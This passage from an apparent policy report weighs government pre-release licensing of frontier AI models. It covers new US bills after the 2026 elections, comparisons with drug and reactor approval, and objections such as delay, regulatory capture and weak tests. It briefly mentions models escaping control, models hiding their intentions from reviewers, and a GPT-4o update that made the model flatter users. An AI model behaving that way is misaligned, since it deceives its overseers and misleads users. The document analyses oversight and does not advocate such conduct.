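| Anthropic's draft, not law | Testing and disclosure, with periodic outside evaluation | Court order only | No reported review period | Registered evaluator, whom the developer may pay | Officials must show imminent danger | No reported rule |

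Of these governments, only China generally requires approval before release, and its review mainly covers the content a service produces. Europe has the strongest powers over dangerous model abilities, but it would normally use them after a model is on the market.

### Since the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 1 December 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and several members are already preparing bills.

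Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The new version would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The new bill would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when developers use an AI system to build its successors.

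On 19 November two Democrats and a Republican outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would combine safety plans and incident reports with an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. One of the three, Celeste Maloy of Utah, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that companies should show "they've done their homework" before a model is widely used. The announcement doesn't say that an official would have to approve that work.

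Other proposals go much further. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, wants AI companies to hold charters like those of national banks and to get federal approval before releasing high-risk systems. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress to operate. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework, which is not yet a bill, doesn't define "AI company". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules are in place.

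On 30 November Amodei published an outline that is closer to a real review. It includes risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests and a government power to block unsafe models. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build the next one. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Bullock says he agrees with many of these ideas but doubts that Anthropic will lobby for them, because the only federal bill it has promoted is the weaker October draft. Amodei has promised to make such laws one of his top priorities, and lawmakers can test that promise by asking Anthropic to endorse a specific bill.

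President Trump will probably veto any strong bill. His administration's March 2026 legislative framework opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone votes. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

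Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation concerned with AI risk, thinks a supermajority for sufficiently strong rules is unlikely without another shocking incident. He has more hope for adding CAISI funding to a spending bill that the president can't easily refuse. That would give the government more skilled testers but no power to act on what they found.

Committee politics may also slow federal legislation. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to keep their own authority over the subject. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, none of the federal proposals had become law.

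Reviews would take time to begin even if Congress voted quickly. The July text gives officials 180 days to write the main rules and developers a year to publish their safety plans. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the first plans would be due in January 2028. OpenAI took less than three months to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, developers could release several more models before the plans were due.

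### Drugs and nuclear reactors

In other industries, governments already block the sale of products they haven't approved. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) substantial evidence from well-controlled trials that the drug works for a stated use, and show that it is safe enough for that use. The trials usually take years, and the FDA then aims to decide on most entirely new drugs within ten months of accepting the application, or six if the drug has priority.

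Nuclear reviews can take longer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to find reasonable assurance that a reactor will adequately protect the public. It accepted an application for NuScale's small reactor design in March 2017, finished its safety evaluation in August 2020 and certified the design in January 2023. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to set deadlines of no more than 18 months for decisions on new reactors.

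In both industries the applicant has the burden of proof, which is manageable because the question is limited. A drug company names a disease, a dose and a group of patients, and reviewers can compare patients who took the drug with similar ones who didn't. A nuclear company submits a fixed design for a machine with one main purpose. Engineers can list the ways its cooling might fail and calculate whether the backup systems would be enough.

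A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. The same model may write poetry, run a company's accounts and look for flaws in a power station's software. Its most dangerous users will also keep changing their methods to defeat its safeguards, whereas patients don't try to make a heart drug fail. Nuclear reactors do have to withstand attackers, but guards and fences help keep those people out, while anyone with an account can attack a public model.

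Regulators approve a drug for a defined use, but doctors can legally prescribe it for other illnesses. Regulators accept this because a trained professional makes the decision and each mistake affects a limited number of patients.

Frontier models also change too quickly for a ten-month review. If OpenAI had waited that long to release GPT-6 Astra, it could have developed several successors in the meantime, and the reviewers would have approved a model that few customers still wanted.

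An earlier step in drug regulation is a better comparison. Before a company first tries a new drug on people, it usually sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. It then waits 30 days, after which the trial can begin unless the FDA has ordered a hold.

The executive order's period of access is also up to 30 days, but the order has no equivalent of the hold. Congress could add one, giving officials a month to find a reason to stop a release. If they found none, the developer could proceed. This would be much faster than full approval, but it would let through any model whose dangers the reviewers failed to find in time.

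### What experts thought in 2024

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), Risto Uuk and colleagues surveyed 76 experts who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They asked how well each of 27 possible measures from the literature would reduce these risks and whether it was technically feasible.

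The experts favoured both reviews and warnings. Three measures had the most support: reporting incidents and sharing security information, audits by outsiders before release, and risk assessments before release. More than 60 per cent of the experts agreed that each would be effective in all four risk areas covered, and more than 40 per cent included each in their preferred combination.

The survey records what a fairly small group believed in 2024, before the incidents of 2026 and before models beat AISI's hardest cyber test in the test's first year. People who study a risk for a living may also be more likely than others to favour measures against it. Respondents could support an outside audit without agreeing on who should pay for it or what should happen if a model failed.

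### Objections to licensing

A licence delays every model, including harmless ones. Reviewers could shorten the delay by starting before the model is finished. They could inspect the developer's security and test partly trained versions during training, then use the last month for tests that need the final model. They could also exempt small updates. But developers often combine small changes, and OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users showed that changes can be harmful together even when each seemed harmless alone.

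A review could also favour established companies. If an outside assessment cost $20 million, it would take up 0.2 per cent of a $10 billion development budget but 20 per cent of a $100 million one. The FRONTIER Act avoids much of this problem by requiring less of smaller developers, but this creates the gap described earlier. A government could instead base testing requirements on what a model can do and pay for small companies' tests.

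Regulators may come to serve the companies they regulate. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, fear that case-by-case review would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Paying reviewers from public funds, publishing their reasons and letting a second organisation repeat their tests would reduce this danger. None of these measures would help if the same few hundred specialists moved back and forth between the companies and the regulator.

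Politicians can capture a regulator too. A president with a general power to refuse models could demand that they give favourable answers about the government, and the Commerce Secretary has already spoken of Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The FRONTIER Act's written findings, expiry dates and court review are useful protections against this, and they work best if the law names the dangers that justify a refusal.

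The objection that tests are weak is harder to answer. Westover and Sheffield argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment on a proposed federal framework, says the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors do not exist yet and will take years to develop. It warns that Congress could override state laws before anything is ready to replace them.

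If a model shows a dangerous ability during a review, that is still good evidence for refusing to approve it. A law could therefore let officials block a model for what they find, without letting its developer advertise a pass as government certification or use it to escape liability. This would not satisfy people who think an undetected danger could lead to human extinction. Their view supports a ban or a long pause more naturally than a licence.

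Finally, a country that reviews its own models may lose ground to rivals abroad. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If the country's lead were four months, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of closed models' lead over published ones, a 30-day review would use up about a quarter of it and a 90-day review about three quarters. The loss would be smaller if the developer kept working on its next model during the review, but then the review would do less to control risks from internal use.

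Allies can also waste time by reviewing a model one after the other. There is a dispute over whether US agencies should see American models before Britain's AISI does. American officials can argue that the companies are under their jurisdiction and that some findings will affect US national security. But AISI has tests that other reviewers may lack, and its results on GPT-6 Astra differed from OpenAI's own. If each government took 30 days and the second had to wait for the first, the developer would lose 60 days. They could test at the same time and finish in 30 if they agreed on how to share secret results.

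### A narrow review and a full assessment

Most of these proposals cover a short list of severe harms, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model escaping control. Europe's AI Act started with a broader definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. When experts later drew up the code of practice, they had to narrow this to risks a developer could test, and they named four for every signatory to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

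A government could run a narrow review of this kind with existing methods if it had the staff and the legal power. AISI has shown that a public body can recruit people who understand frontier models and build tests that developers take seriously. Cyber abilities would be the easiest to assess. Reviewers would be less confident in their judgements about biology, and least confident about whether a model was hiding its intentions.

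A full assessment of social consequences could not fit into the same month. The Office of Technology Assessment took an average of 18 months to complete a full study, and it didn't have to approve or refuse anything. To refuse a model because of its effect on jobs, an official would have to predict what thousands of employers would do with it, then decide how many lost jobs its benefits were worth. Voters and legislators have a better claim than a testing agency to make that second judgement.

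Governments can instead study these wider effects continuously, rather than release by release. For example, a labour ministry could follow hiring in the occupations that use AI most and propose retraining or tax changes. It would not have to work out which model was responsible, and developers could release models without waiting for the ministry to collect several years of data.
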